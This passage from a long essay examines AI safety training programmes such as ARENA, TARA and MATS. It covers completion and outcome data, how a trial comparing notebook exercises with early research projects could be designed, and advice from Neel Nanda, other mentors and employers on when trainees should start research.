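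One participant said the main benefit was the "structure and motivation" to do the work at all, rather than speed. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, provides some support for this view. It taught parts of the ARENA curriculum in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, to people who could not leave their jobs or studies. They met every Saturday for 14 weeks and covered about one ARENA day per week, with a remote teaching assistant. The last three weeks were for a project.

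Of the 21 people who started TARA, 19 (90 percent) finished. On average, those 19 put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 percent, and nine of them put it at 30 percent or lower. The gap between these figures and the completion rate exaggerates TARA's effect, since TARA left out reinforcement learning and counted people as finishing if they attended ten of the 14 sessions and did a project. Participants also paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, which they lost if they dropped out. Still, 14 Saturdays is a long commitment for people with jobs, and a high completion rate is easier to verify than a rise in confidence.

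The course cost about 900 Australian dollars per participant, though volunteers did much of the organising and the venues were free. It is a cheap way to find out whether someone can handle the material before they give up a job for it.

Of TARA's participants, 37 percent thought its length was about right, 37 percent thought it was a little too long and 26 percent thought it was a little too short. TARA concludes that 14 weeks was a good length, but the answers could also mean that people with different backgrounds needed different amounts of teaching. Some participants felt held back by working with partners at a different level. The expertise reversal effect would predict both complaints in a mixed group on a fixed schedule.

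### Longer projects and jobs

Across the three ARENA rounds, 19 of 82 participants thought the course was too short and two thought it was too long. Some participants in every round wanted more time for the capstone project. In summer 2026, those who wanted a longer course mostly wanted time to review the material, organise what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind.

These requests don't show that people would learn more from a longer project. Only 12 of the 82 named the capstone as their favourite part of the course, and in one round that category also included careers sessions. When ARENA asked participants for the most valuable thing they had gained, the capstone accounted for five of 92 answers in the first two rounds, far fewer than skills, contacts or confidence. But one week is little time for research, so participants may have been judging a project that ended just as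 it became interesting.

Six people in ARENA's summer 2026 round had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety by the end of the course, but all six had received their offers before it began. Another six were applying for jobs, and two of those applications had come about through being at ARENA. In the autumn 2025 round, one person found a part-time role through the course and at least two began job applications because of it. ARENA can therefore point to a few job opportunities per round that came from the course.

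TARA's organisers report that its 19 finishers gained one place on a research programme and three part-time roles in AI safety. They attribute the roles directly to experience from the three-week projects, which participants published as code or blog posts where they could. Employers can look at a finished project more easily than at a completed notebook, so a project may help someone get hired even if it teaches them no more than further exercises would. The organisers think ready-made project proposals would improve the results, which fits Nanda's advice that beginners take a question from someone else.

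### What happens to MATS alumni

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46 percent) responded. Of the respondents, 78 percent were working on alignment, 49 percent in a job or internship and 29 percent independently. Since joining MATS, 68 percent of respondents had published alignment research, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong.

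More than half of the alumni did not answer, and those who had left the field had less reason to. The 72 responses, at a 46 percent response rate, imply about 157 alumni. Of the respondents, 78 percent, or 56 people, worked on alignment. From the survey alone, the true share could be anywhere from 36 percent (56 / 157), if none of the other 85 alumni worked on alignment, to 90 percent ((56 + 85) / 157), if all of them did.

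Later figures cover different groups of alumni. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS said that about 80 percent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, but elsewhere it limited this figure to people who had graduated before 2025. The 75 percent figure given earlier includes all alumni from before 2026. It may be lower because recent alumni are doing worse, or only because some of them are still studying.

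In the 2024 survey, 82 percent of respondents called fellow participants the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, compared with 72 percent for mentors. This is similar to Feldon and colleagues' finding that doctoral students improved more in laboratories where postdocs joined the discussions. Alumni thought the least valuable mentors were generally those with little time or mentoring experience.

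In MATS's analysis of late-2025 survey responses from 106 alumni, 32 said the programme had improved their research or technical skill, 30 said it had strengthened their CV, 24 cited professional connections and 21 cited a reference from their mentor. The accompanying text says that connections and credentials dominate, but skill was the most common of these answers. Much of the benefit that alumni describe would help them get a job without making them better researchers, so job figures can't show how much a project taught someone.

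Three alumni who went into a project later felt that they had missed some technical training. One would have preferred to attend MATS a year later, after gaining machine learning skills at ARENA. Another would probably have spent the time improving their coding, and a third thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Three remarks are too few to show how common this is.

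People who attend both kinds of programme make the two hard to compare. An ARENA participant who later joins MATS and gets a job counts as a success for both. Some people go the other way, from a fellowship to ARENA.

### Publications and time

Counting publications does not depend on alumni answering a survey. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* uses a list of papers by former fellows. Fellows who stopped after the main programme can be compared with those who went on to the extension:

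| MATS cohort | Published, main programme only | Published, with extension |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (winter 2023–24) | 14 of 26 | 19 of 25 |
| 6 | 26 of 42 | 31 of 33 |
| 7 | 19 of 27 | 37 of 46 |
| 8 | 10 of 21 | 47 of 75 |
| All four | 59% | 75% |

More time on a project probably helps people finish a paper, but MATS chooses who gets an extension, and fellows whose projects are going badly may not apply for one, so the table can't show how much the extra time helps. Recent cohorts also look worse because they have had less time to publish. Only 12 of 87 fellows from cohort 9 had published anything when MATS made the count, at most about six months after the programme ended. A programme that judged its latest changes by publications would therefore nearly always conclude that it was getting worse.

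### A training phase before the project

Nanda's stream at MATS puts a shorter training phase before the main project. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications*, about 32 people in the round that began in September 2025 were to do five weeks of paid online exploration, and about eight of them would then do 12 weeks of research in Berkeley. Nanda says in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open* that the first phase is meant to teach useful research skills even to people who go no further. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

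In cohort 8, between eight and ten people who did only the first phase wrote papers based on their short projects, with Nanda's help, and five found other MATS mentors. Some people can therefore produce publishable work soon after a few weeks of preparation. However, applicants first had to complete a research task of 12 to 20 hours, so everyone admitted had already shown that they could make some progress on an open question. Nanda also uses the phase to choose who continues, so any differences between the eight who stay and the 24 who leave would mostly reflect his choices.

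### Whether coding tests and courses predict mentors' ratings

If coding skill limited how well people did on projects, fellows with better coding scores should get better ratings from their mentors. MATS (2026) tests this in one of 31 analyses of its applicants and fellows. The analyses use internal data but are unsigned, so they may not represent MATS's official view.

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, with two outcomes. The AUC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so 0.5 means the test does no better than chance. The correlation measures how closely the ranking of fellows by test score matches their ranking by mentor rating.

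| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Coding scores predicted which applicants were admitted, but not how well mentors thought the fellows did. Across the three cohorts combined, the correlation between coding scores and mentors' assessments was about −0.09, with a 95 percent interval of roughly −0.23 to 0.05, so a strong positive relationship among fellows is unlikely.

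Coding may still be useful for research despite this result. The comparison includes only accepted applicants, and a mentor who accepts someone with a weak coding score has presumably seen another strength, such as good earlier research. Someone with an excellent score may get in with fewer other strengths. Among fellows, low coding scores will then tend to go with other strengths, which can hide a real benefit of coding. A general programming test may also miss the skills that machine learning projects need.

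The result is more useful for people who could already get into MATS. Among them, higher coding scores do not predict better research, which fits the idea that technical skill helps up to a threshold. Someone near the MATS admission standard has little reason to expect another month of programming exercises to improve their project.

Other information from applications predicts mentors' ratings slightly better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* reports that education, coding scores and similar features together accounted for 8 percent of the variation in mentors' ratings in cohort 7. In cohorts 8 and 9, which added reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence, the figures were 34 and 26 percent. But each model used several predictors and data from only 55 to 67 fellows, and adding predictors always improves the apparent fit. Chance could explain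 all of the 8 percent and much of the other two figures. Research independence seemed to help predict ratings in both cohorts where it was scored.

There is even less evidence about earlier courses. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* counted how many kinds of AI safety activity, such as courses and research programmes, each summer 2026 applicant had taken part in. The count hardly predicted whether any mentor's stream would rank them for a place (AUC 0.52). This result covers only selection, because mentors had not yet rated that cohort. A fault in the application form also mixed up the details of courses and research programmes, so MATS can't reliably use those details to check whether applicants who had taken ARENA did better. MATS could easily fix the form and compare ARENA graduates with other fellows, though people who choose to take ARENA probably differ from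 those who don't.

### A cheaper comparison group

MATS could learn more about its effect by checking what fellows and waitlisted applicants who never got a place are doing two years later. Those waitlisted applicants are much more similar to fellows than ordinary applicants are. For summer 2026, MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more applicants on its waiting list.

With 120 fellows and 63 others, such a comparison would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, for example if 75 percent of fellows and 55 percent of the others worked in AI safety. The fellows would still have ranked higher to begin with. A lottery for the last few places would remove that difference, but only among the few people who entered it.

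Comparing MATS participants with people on the waiting list would show whether MATS helps people enter the field. It would not show when a trainee should move from exercises to projects, because some people on the waiting list would do another fellowship and others would go back to their jobs.

### How large a trial would have to be

To test the effect of timing, a trial has to give similar people the same total training time and change only how they divide it between notebooks and a project. For example, a ten-week programme could randomly assign half its participants to six weeks of notebooks followed by a four-week project, and the other half to two weeks of notebooks followed by an eight-week project. Both groups would have the same teaching assistants and the same number of hours with a mentor.

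The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of size d at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

For d = 0.5 this gives 63 people per group, or 64 with a small correction, so the trial needs 128 people. At about 27 people per round, that is roughly five ARENA rounds, which would take more than a year and a half at three rounds a year. For d = 0.3, each group needs about 175 people. The total of 350 would take 13 rounds and more than four years, and the curriculum would change a great deal in that time. MATS also runs three cohorts a year, and if each had 120 fellows, one year would provide enough people for either trial. But most MATS fellows have already learned the technical basics, so the result would be weak evidence about beginners.

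An effect of 0.5 is roughly the average benefit of worked examples in mathematics. Changing how people divide ten weeks between guided and open-ended work might well have a smaller effect, since both groups would get some of each.

Other features of the trial change the number. Each row below changes one thing, starting from 64 people per group.

| Change | Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|---|
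| Test everyone at the start as well | First and last scores correlate at 0.53, the average Simonsmeier and colleagues found | 46 |
| Some people drop out | 10 percent leave | 71 |
| Trainees share mentors | Four per mentor, with a tenth of the variation in scores due to the mentor | 83 |
| One unreliable grader | Half of the variation in scores is error | 128 |
| Two such graders | The trial uses the average of their scores | 96 |

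Testing people at the start is worthwhile because it removes some of the variation that has nothing to do with the training, but good grading matters even more. Using two unreliable graders instead of one reduces the number of people needed in each group by 32. That is 64 fewer people in total, or more than two ARENA rounds, and paying for the extra grading is far cheaper than training them.

The average result could also be misleading. The expertise reversal effect predicts that an early project will help experienced trainees and harm beginners. If it helped half the trainees by 0.5 and harmed the other half by 0.5, the average effect would be zero and timing would appear to make no difference. But the difference between the two halves would be 1.0, which 128 people would be enough to detect with 80 percent power if half were beginners. The organisers should therefore test everyone's technical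 and research skills first, randomise separately within each skill level, and state beforehand that they will compare the levels.

Some applicants will refuse random assignment, and those who get the version of the training they didn't want may leave. Trainees in the same office will also swap notebooks and project ideas, which makes the groups more alike. Running the two versions in different cities would reduce this, but any difference between the cities would look like an effect of the training.

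### Outcomes that outsiders can score

Mentors' ratings would be a poor main outcome for this trial because mentors know how each trainee has spent their time, and their ratings seem to reflect mostly one overall impression. At MATS, mentors score fellows separately on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor explains 60 to 69 percent of the variation across all four scores. A fellow can be good at all four, but a mentor who likes a fellow's code may also rate their judgement generously. Such ratings could not show whether one kind of training improves technique and the other improves judgement.

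Separate tasks, which people outside the programme score without knowing who did what training, would be more informative:

| Task | How to score it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repair and extend unfamiliar research code without AI | Automatic tests | Measures technique more than judgement |
| Find the faults in a draft paper with planted errors | A list of faults fixed beforehand | Somebody else has already chosen the question |
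| Write a two-page research proposal | Two outside researchers, working separately | Graders may disagree about what is promising |
| Investigate a new question for three days | Outside researchers read the report and the records of each experiment | Expensive to run and grade |
| Publish research within two years | Search public records for every trainee | Slow, and depends partly on mentors and co-authors |

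The three-day investigation comes closest to the skill in question. Trainees would have to narrow down the question, choose a method and decide when to stop, and graders could check from the records whether the report leaves out failed experiments. Everyone should get the same question, since some are much easier to make progress on, and it should be on a subject neither group has studied. A separate version with AI agents would show how well trainees direct and check the agents.

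MATS already has tests that organisers could adapt. Its paper *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 applicants for summer 2026 took a test of research taste. Another MATS paper, *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, uses scores from a take-home task that 87 applicants completed. A programme could use older versions of these tests for practice and keep a new one for the trial.

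Graded documents are not necessarily good measures. MATS has reviewers score fellows' research plans. In MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, these scores correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings (0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three cohorts) and hardly at all with whether fellows later published. The scores may reflect something that mentors overlook, or they may be mostly noise. Having two people separately grade 30 old plans would help show which, and any programme planning a trial should first do this with its own tasks.

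The organisers should also choose one main outcome in advance. With five independent outcomes and no real effect, the chance that at least one reaches significance at the 5 percent level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

Programmes that can't recruit 128 people could start with smaller questions, using a crossover experiment in which every trainee tries both methods on different topics. Half would attempt a problem before the notebook on steering vectors and after the notebook on patching, while the other half would do the reverse. Because each trainee's results are compared with their own, about 34 people, little more than one ARENA round, would be enough to detect d = 0.5 if scores on the two topics correlate at 0.5. This design suits short lessons better than long projects, because trainees who have finished one research project are no longer beginners when they start the second.

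## What research mentors and employers advise

Trainees can't wait for trials like these, so most rely on advice from people who supervise or hire researchers. Advisers disagree about how much to study before starting research, partly because they have different kinds of alignment work in mind.

### Nanda's timetable

Neel Nanda's guide for would-be interpretability researchers, last updated in September 2025, has the most detailed timetable. It is for people who already know basic Python and the main ideas of machine learning.

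| Stage | Length | Work | When to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basics | At most one month, or about 200 working hours | Build a small transformer, learn a few core techniques, skim papers | When the month is over, ready or not |
| Small projects | Two to four weeks | Throwaway projects of one to five days each | Gradually, by taking on longer projects |
| Larger projects | No fixed end | Sprints of one to two weeks, with public reports on those that go well | After each sprint, unless the project is going very well |

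The core techniques include activation patching and training simple classifiers to read a concept from a model's activations. Nanda recommends a few ARENA chapters for learning them and tells learners to skip the rest ruthlessly. The exercise on steering vectors also belongs at this stage. Nanda often sees people with an academic background spend months reading papers before they write any code, and considers this a mistake.

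Nanda doesn't expect anyone to feel ready after a month. Learners will find gaps in their knowledge once they start a project, and can then fill them knowing what the material is for. Cognitive load theory suggests a drawback in having to learn the material while keeping track of the project. Nanda partly allows for this by saying it is fine to stop for half a day to study.

One suggested small project starts from a paper that found a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether the model refuses requests. Learners can repeat the study on another model fairly easily because they can reuse the data, but looking for a similar direction for another concept is harder because they have to make new data. Another suggested project uses models trained to hide a secret word, which learners try to find with as many methods as they can. They have to choose the methods themselves,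 but they can check their answer.

Learners who have learned nothing in two hours on a small project should try another approach, and after two or three dead ends they can pick another problem. On larger projects, they should probably change approach after five hours without learning anything, and seriously consider changing project after two days.

Changing projects is also the default at the end of each sprint, because beginners usually choose their first projects badly and then find them hard to give up. But Nanda warns against switching so often that beginners never learn how to get unstuck. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested had a similar fault. Dropping a project quickly makes much more sense for practice than for producing a good paper.

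### Learning the fastest skills first

Nanda's order depends on how soon a learner finds out whether they did something well:

| Feedback arrives within | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes or hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; deciding when to drop a direction; recognising bad ideas in advance |
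| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

A beginner who starts by learning to choose ideas has very few examples to learn from. A trainee who runs ten experiments a day for 12 weeks, or 60 working days, gets 600 results. If they work in two-week sprints, they decide only six times whether to continue. If they spend the whole period on one idea, they find out at most once whether it was good.

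The fast skills also make the slow feedback more informative. When a project fails, someone who writes unreliable code can't tell whether the idea was wrong or the code was.

However, fast feedback can mislead. A trainee learns within minutes that an experiment ran and produced a neat plot, but may not learn for weeks that the plot doesn't support their claim. Nanda counts spotting such misleading results as a slow skill. *A model of research skill*, an article based partly on interviews with Nanda and other researchers, suggests that research is harder to learn than programming because its feedback is worse.

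### How people acquire research taste

Nanda uses "research taste" to mean all the judgements a project requires when there is no obvious right answer, such as which odd result to investigate and which experiment would convince a sceptic. Nanda thinks this taste is mostly learned, and compares learning it to training a neural network, which starts out poor and needs many examples with feedback. Research supplies these examples slowly, so Nanda's advice is mainly about finding faster sources.

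A mentor is the best source of feedback for a trainee. Before a meeting, the trainee writes down some questions and the answers they expect from the mentor. They then ask the questions, find out why any answers differed from their predictions, and repeat the mentor's reasoning in their own words so that the mentor can correct it. They can also score their own research ideas out of ten before seeing the mentor's scores. A trainee who brings five questions to each of 12 weekly meetings can compare 60 predictions with the mentor's answers during a single project.

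Trainees can do something similar with published papers by reading the introduction, predicting the methods and main results, and then reading the rest. They can do this every day without a mentor, but journals and conferences publish few failed projects, so papers provide little practice at recognising bad ideas.

Both exercises teach trainees to predict what other researchers think, which is useful only if those researchers are right. Nanda acknowledges that many mentors are not great researchers, and that many papers are misleading or false. Trainees therefore also need to see some of their own ideas succeed or fail. Nanda finds that beginners usually become confident in their ideas well before the ideas are any good. Nanda thinks watching one or two favourite ideas fail is a good way to correct this, especially if the trainee wrote down beforehand why they expected success.

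Research taste developed in another field often transfers poorly and can come with unhelpful habits. Nanda advises even experienced researchers to go through the small-project stage when they move into interpretability, although they will probably get through it faster. This fits Kalyuga's view that expertise is relative to a task.

### What guidance remains after the exercises

Trainees on this timetable stop doing exercises after a month, but they still get plenty of help. They can take a question from a list of suggested projects, or extend an existing paper using its method. After each small project, they spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what went wrong and what they would do differently.

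Mentors can suggest ideas, point out earlier research and standard comparisons, and look for faults in the results. Nanda was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made, and counts pressing people to drop failing projects among the most valuable things a mentor does. Nanda suggests that trainees without a mentor write to a paper's first author instead of its most famous author, because junior researchers have more time.

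Nanda wrote most of the guide for people who have no mentor yet, but it is weakest for them. They review their own work, so they can miss a mistake when they make it and again when they check. Nanda tells them to spend five minutes listing ways their conclusion could be false before they test it, and to ask a language model for harsh criticism, though Nanda doubts that asking a model will work. Without a mentor, the small-project stage is fairly close to the unassisted discovery that did badly in experiments.

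Other advisers try to limit what beginners take on. *Advice on pursuing technical AI safety research* suggests replicating machine learning papers and then making small changes, to practise skills rather than find a new result. It recommends that beginners pick something very simple, because finishing too soon is better than getting stuck halfway. People new to machine learning should probably not start with a paper on alignment or reinforcement learning.

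The results of independent research vary a lot. Hobbhahn, in *Some advice on independent research*, reports good experiences from a year of it alongside a doctorate, but worries that bad experiences discourage others.

### Advice for theoretical work

Interpretability researchers can often test an idea within minutes, but theoretical alignment researchers seldom can. People who advise theoretical researchers disagree with Nanda and with each other.

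John Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for people who want to work on the theory of agents, which for Wentworth include living things and markets as well as AI systems. Wentworth recommends studying a lot and lists courses in subjects including mathematics, physics, programming, economics and biology. Wentworth used three textbooks and two courses to learn linear algebra, then took two more courses on linear systems. Nanda considers linear algebra the most useful mathematics for a beginner, but suggests learning it from a series of videos and some exercises.

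Wentworth argues that researchers need a large stock of ideas from other fields because nobody yet knows which tools the alignment problem needs. If the field's own tools were enough, the problem would not be so mysterious. A first course in a subject is usually enough to recognise later where it might help.

In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), Wentworth advises people who already have a broad technical background to try working on the problem and see how it goes. That background probably means graduate-level knowledge, but not necessarily a doctorate. Undergraduates could spend a summer on a project to find out which tools are useful. Wentworth doesn't ask people to finish studying before they start, and suggests they keep 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and try each new tool on one of them.

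*Build knowledge base first or backchain* is an online discussion of whether to study the foundations first or start from a problem and learn what it requires. In it, Thomas Kwa, who had spent about a year training, objects that Wentworth's guide requires too much background before any work on the problem. He recommends learning the obviously necessary mathematics and picking up the rest as needed.

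Kwa also doubts that textbooks prepare people for the hardest steps. For example, a researcher who wants an AI system to behave conservatively must decide what "conservatively" means and whether the idea is worth keeping before writing any equations, which is closer to philosophy than to mathematics. Kwa suggests doing half a doctorate or working with someone experienced to prepare for this conceptual work, and is pessimistic about most people who attempt it independently.

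Another participant, CharlesRW, defends studying subjects in order. Someone who learns a tool for one problem may know it only through an untypical example and fail to recognise other problems it suits. CharlesRW offers no evidence, but Sweller and Cooper's results on unfamiliar problems make the concern reasonable. CharlesRW advises studying the basic mathematics in order and learning most other things when necessary, which is closer to Kwa's advice than the argument suggests.

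tsvibt wrote *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* for people who want to work out how to design an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does what humans want. tsvibt advises them to start at once, recommending a small amount of reading and suggesting "not reading very much more", because nobody has yet even stated the important problems well.

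tsvibt recommends that beginners play a game called Builder/Breaker, in which they propose a complete design for a safe and useful AGI and then look for the fundamental reason it would fail. They might break five proposals, come up with one or two of their own, and break those as well. tsvibt prefers complete designs because someone who works on a single component can move the difficulty to another part of the system without noticing.

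This game provides quick feedback in a subject that has little. But the players have to judge for themselves whether an objection is fatal, and beginners may judge badly. Nobody has a correct AGI design to check a failed argument against, the way a physics student can check a textbook. Kwa's experienced collaborator would help beginners judge objections. tsvibt, by contrast, wants mentors to give motivated trainees firm but very abstract advice, so that the trainees develop their own ways of thinking.

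tsvibt admits to giving no evidence for this advice, and describes a decade of work on the problem and several attempts at mentoring "with unknown success". tsvibt also tells people who mainly want a job to look for a different guide.

Advisers agree more about doctorates than their conclusions suggest. Nanda thinks a doctorate is often a bad idea, because it takes four to six years that a student could spend on a company's research team, and because supervisors vary greatly. But Nanda also thinks it is a good place to learn to set a research agenda, which companies often do for their staff. Nanda and Kwa value the chance to work with better researchers more than the degree itself. Nanda advises doctoral students to review their alternatives at least every six months and leave if they find a better one.

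### How far to trust mentors

Wentworth observes that alignment researchers give very different advice about how to enter the field, and that their advice usually matches the path they took. The advisers cited here fit this pattern. Wentworth, who credits ideas from many subjects, recommends studying widely. Nanda, who has no doctorate, discourages most people from getting one but admits to being biased.

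Copying a successful researcher's path may not produce the same success. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda attributed rapid success mostly to luck, including entering interpretability when it was tiny and growing fast, which newcomers in 2026 can't do.

Mentors also see an unusual group of trainees. The entry task for Nanda's MATS stream screens out applicants who can't yet make progress on an open question. Those applicants may need more time to learn the foundations, and Nanda is less likely to find out what happens to them.

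Successful people are also easier to notice and remember. Suppose that 300 people start projects after a month of study and 20 percent of them become researchers, while 100 people study for a year first and 30 percent succeed. A mentor who later meets all the successful people will meet 60 early starters and 30 who studied longer. Starting early will look like the usual way to succeed, even though it had a lower success rate.

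Mentors are more reliable about what they see repeatedly. Nanda has watched many beginners get attached to bad ideas, so this mistake is probably common among people like them. Nanda has much less evidence that one month of basics is better than three, because judging this would require knowing how the same trainees would have done with more preparation.

The timetable also depends on the subject. Projects of one to five days suit interpretability because its experiments are quick. A trainee who studies how people respond to AI advice may need weeks to recruit participants. They could still learn the fast skills first by analysing existing data, but each stage would take a different number of days.

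### What employers find hard to hire

Employers assess people at a later stage than mentors do, because they have to decide whether someone can do the work. In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. John Teichman conducted and analysed all of them. The MATS report gives overall impressions without counts, so it is often unclear whether most interviewees held a view or only a few did.

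The main problem for technical organisations was a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each can mentor only a few people well, so organisations with the money to hire juniors may still turn them away. These organisations look for people who need little supervision and can contribute almost immediately.

This leaves much of the training to someone else. Fellowships such as MATS provide some of it, but they need experienced mentors too. When mentors are scarce, a trainee who can already run experiments reliably takes up less of their time, which is an argument for learning the basics well before applying.

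Employers still wanted deeper technical training, the kind machine learning bootcamps give. They also wanted people who could navigate large codebases, write code quickly or carefully as the task required, and communicate across teams. But exercising research taste without constant guidance was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop.

Nanda also reports that weak engineering is one of the most common reasons for turning down otherwise promising researchers. Nanda's timetable prepares people for independent research and often for academic laboratories, but most companies expect considerably more engineering skill, so a trainee can be ready to leave notebooks long before they are ready for an engineering job at an AI company. Doing more notebooks may not close this gap, because they mostly consist of short functions that someone has already separated from each other. Nanda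 advises working in larger codebases and programming alongside experienced people. MATS's interviewees similarly suggested giving fellows a large shared codebase to contribute to.

When hiring, employers put most weight on having worked with the person or on a recommendation from a researcher they trust. They found this more informative than degrees, interviews or even publications. This gives trainees who want to be hired a reason to start a mentored project early, but it is little evidence of how people learn.

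According to MATS Research, a three-month fellowship project often doesn't show whether someone can work independently. A fellow who gets good advice every week may produce the same paper as one who would have made the right decisions alone. Some employers nevertheless wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many people. These trials would show whether someone works well in a particular organisation, but a month gives people even less time to show whether they can direct their own research.

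MATS runs fellowships and ended its report with an appeal for donations, so it has an interest in concluding that fellowships matter for hiring. The criticism of three-month projects is more convincing because it is less flattering to MATS, although it also supports the case for funding extensions.

### Junior jobs and AI

Interviewees expected organisations to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, because AI would do more of it. They said senior engineers already got much more out of AI tools than junior engineers did. Experienced engineers notice when a model's code is badly designed and correct it, while junior engineers often accept code that someone later has to rewrite.

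In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS and sorted researchers into types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, while "Connectors" develop new ideas that link theory with experiments. Most organisations wanted Iterators and few wanted Connectors, partly because many small organisations already had a founder with a research agenda and needed people to carry it out.

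In late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments.

This seems to favour trainees moving to open-ended projects early, since notebooks teach little about choosing a direction. But yams and colleagues also found that inexperienced Connectors tended to contribute little. People became good Connectors by reading widely and regularly debating their ideas with other researchers, which took a long time. Someone who works alone on an ambitious project has freedom but misses that debate. Iterators could be useful much sooner if they had technical ability, a problem to work on and a supportive community.

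Senior engineers who succeed with AI tools had years of technical practice before they had the tools, so their success doesn't show that juniors can skip that practice.

Forecasts of future jobs are the weakest part of this evidence. Interviewees in 2024 did not consistently agree about future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, though the types still seemed useful and the emphasis was shifting. Hiring managers know why they turned down last year's applicants but have no comparable knowledge of what AI will be able to do in five years, so a trainee choosing what to learn over the next few months should give those reasons more weight than the forecasts.
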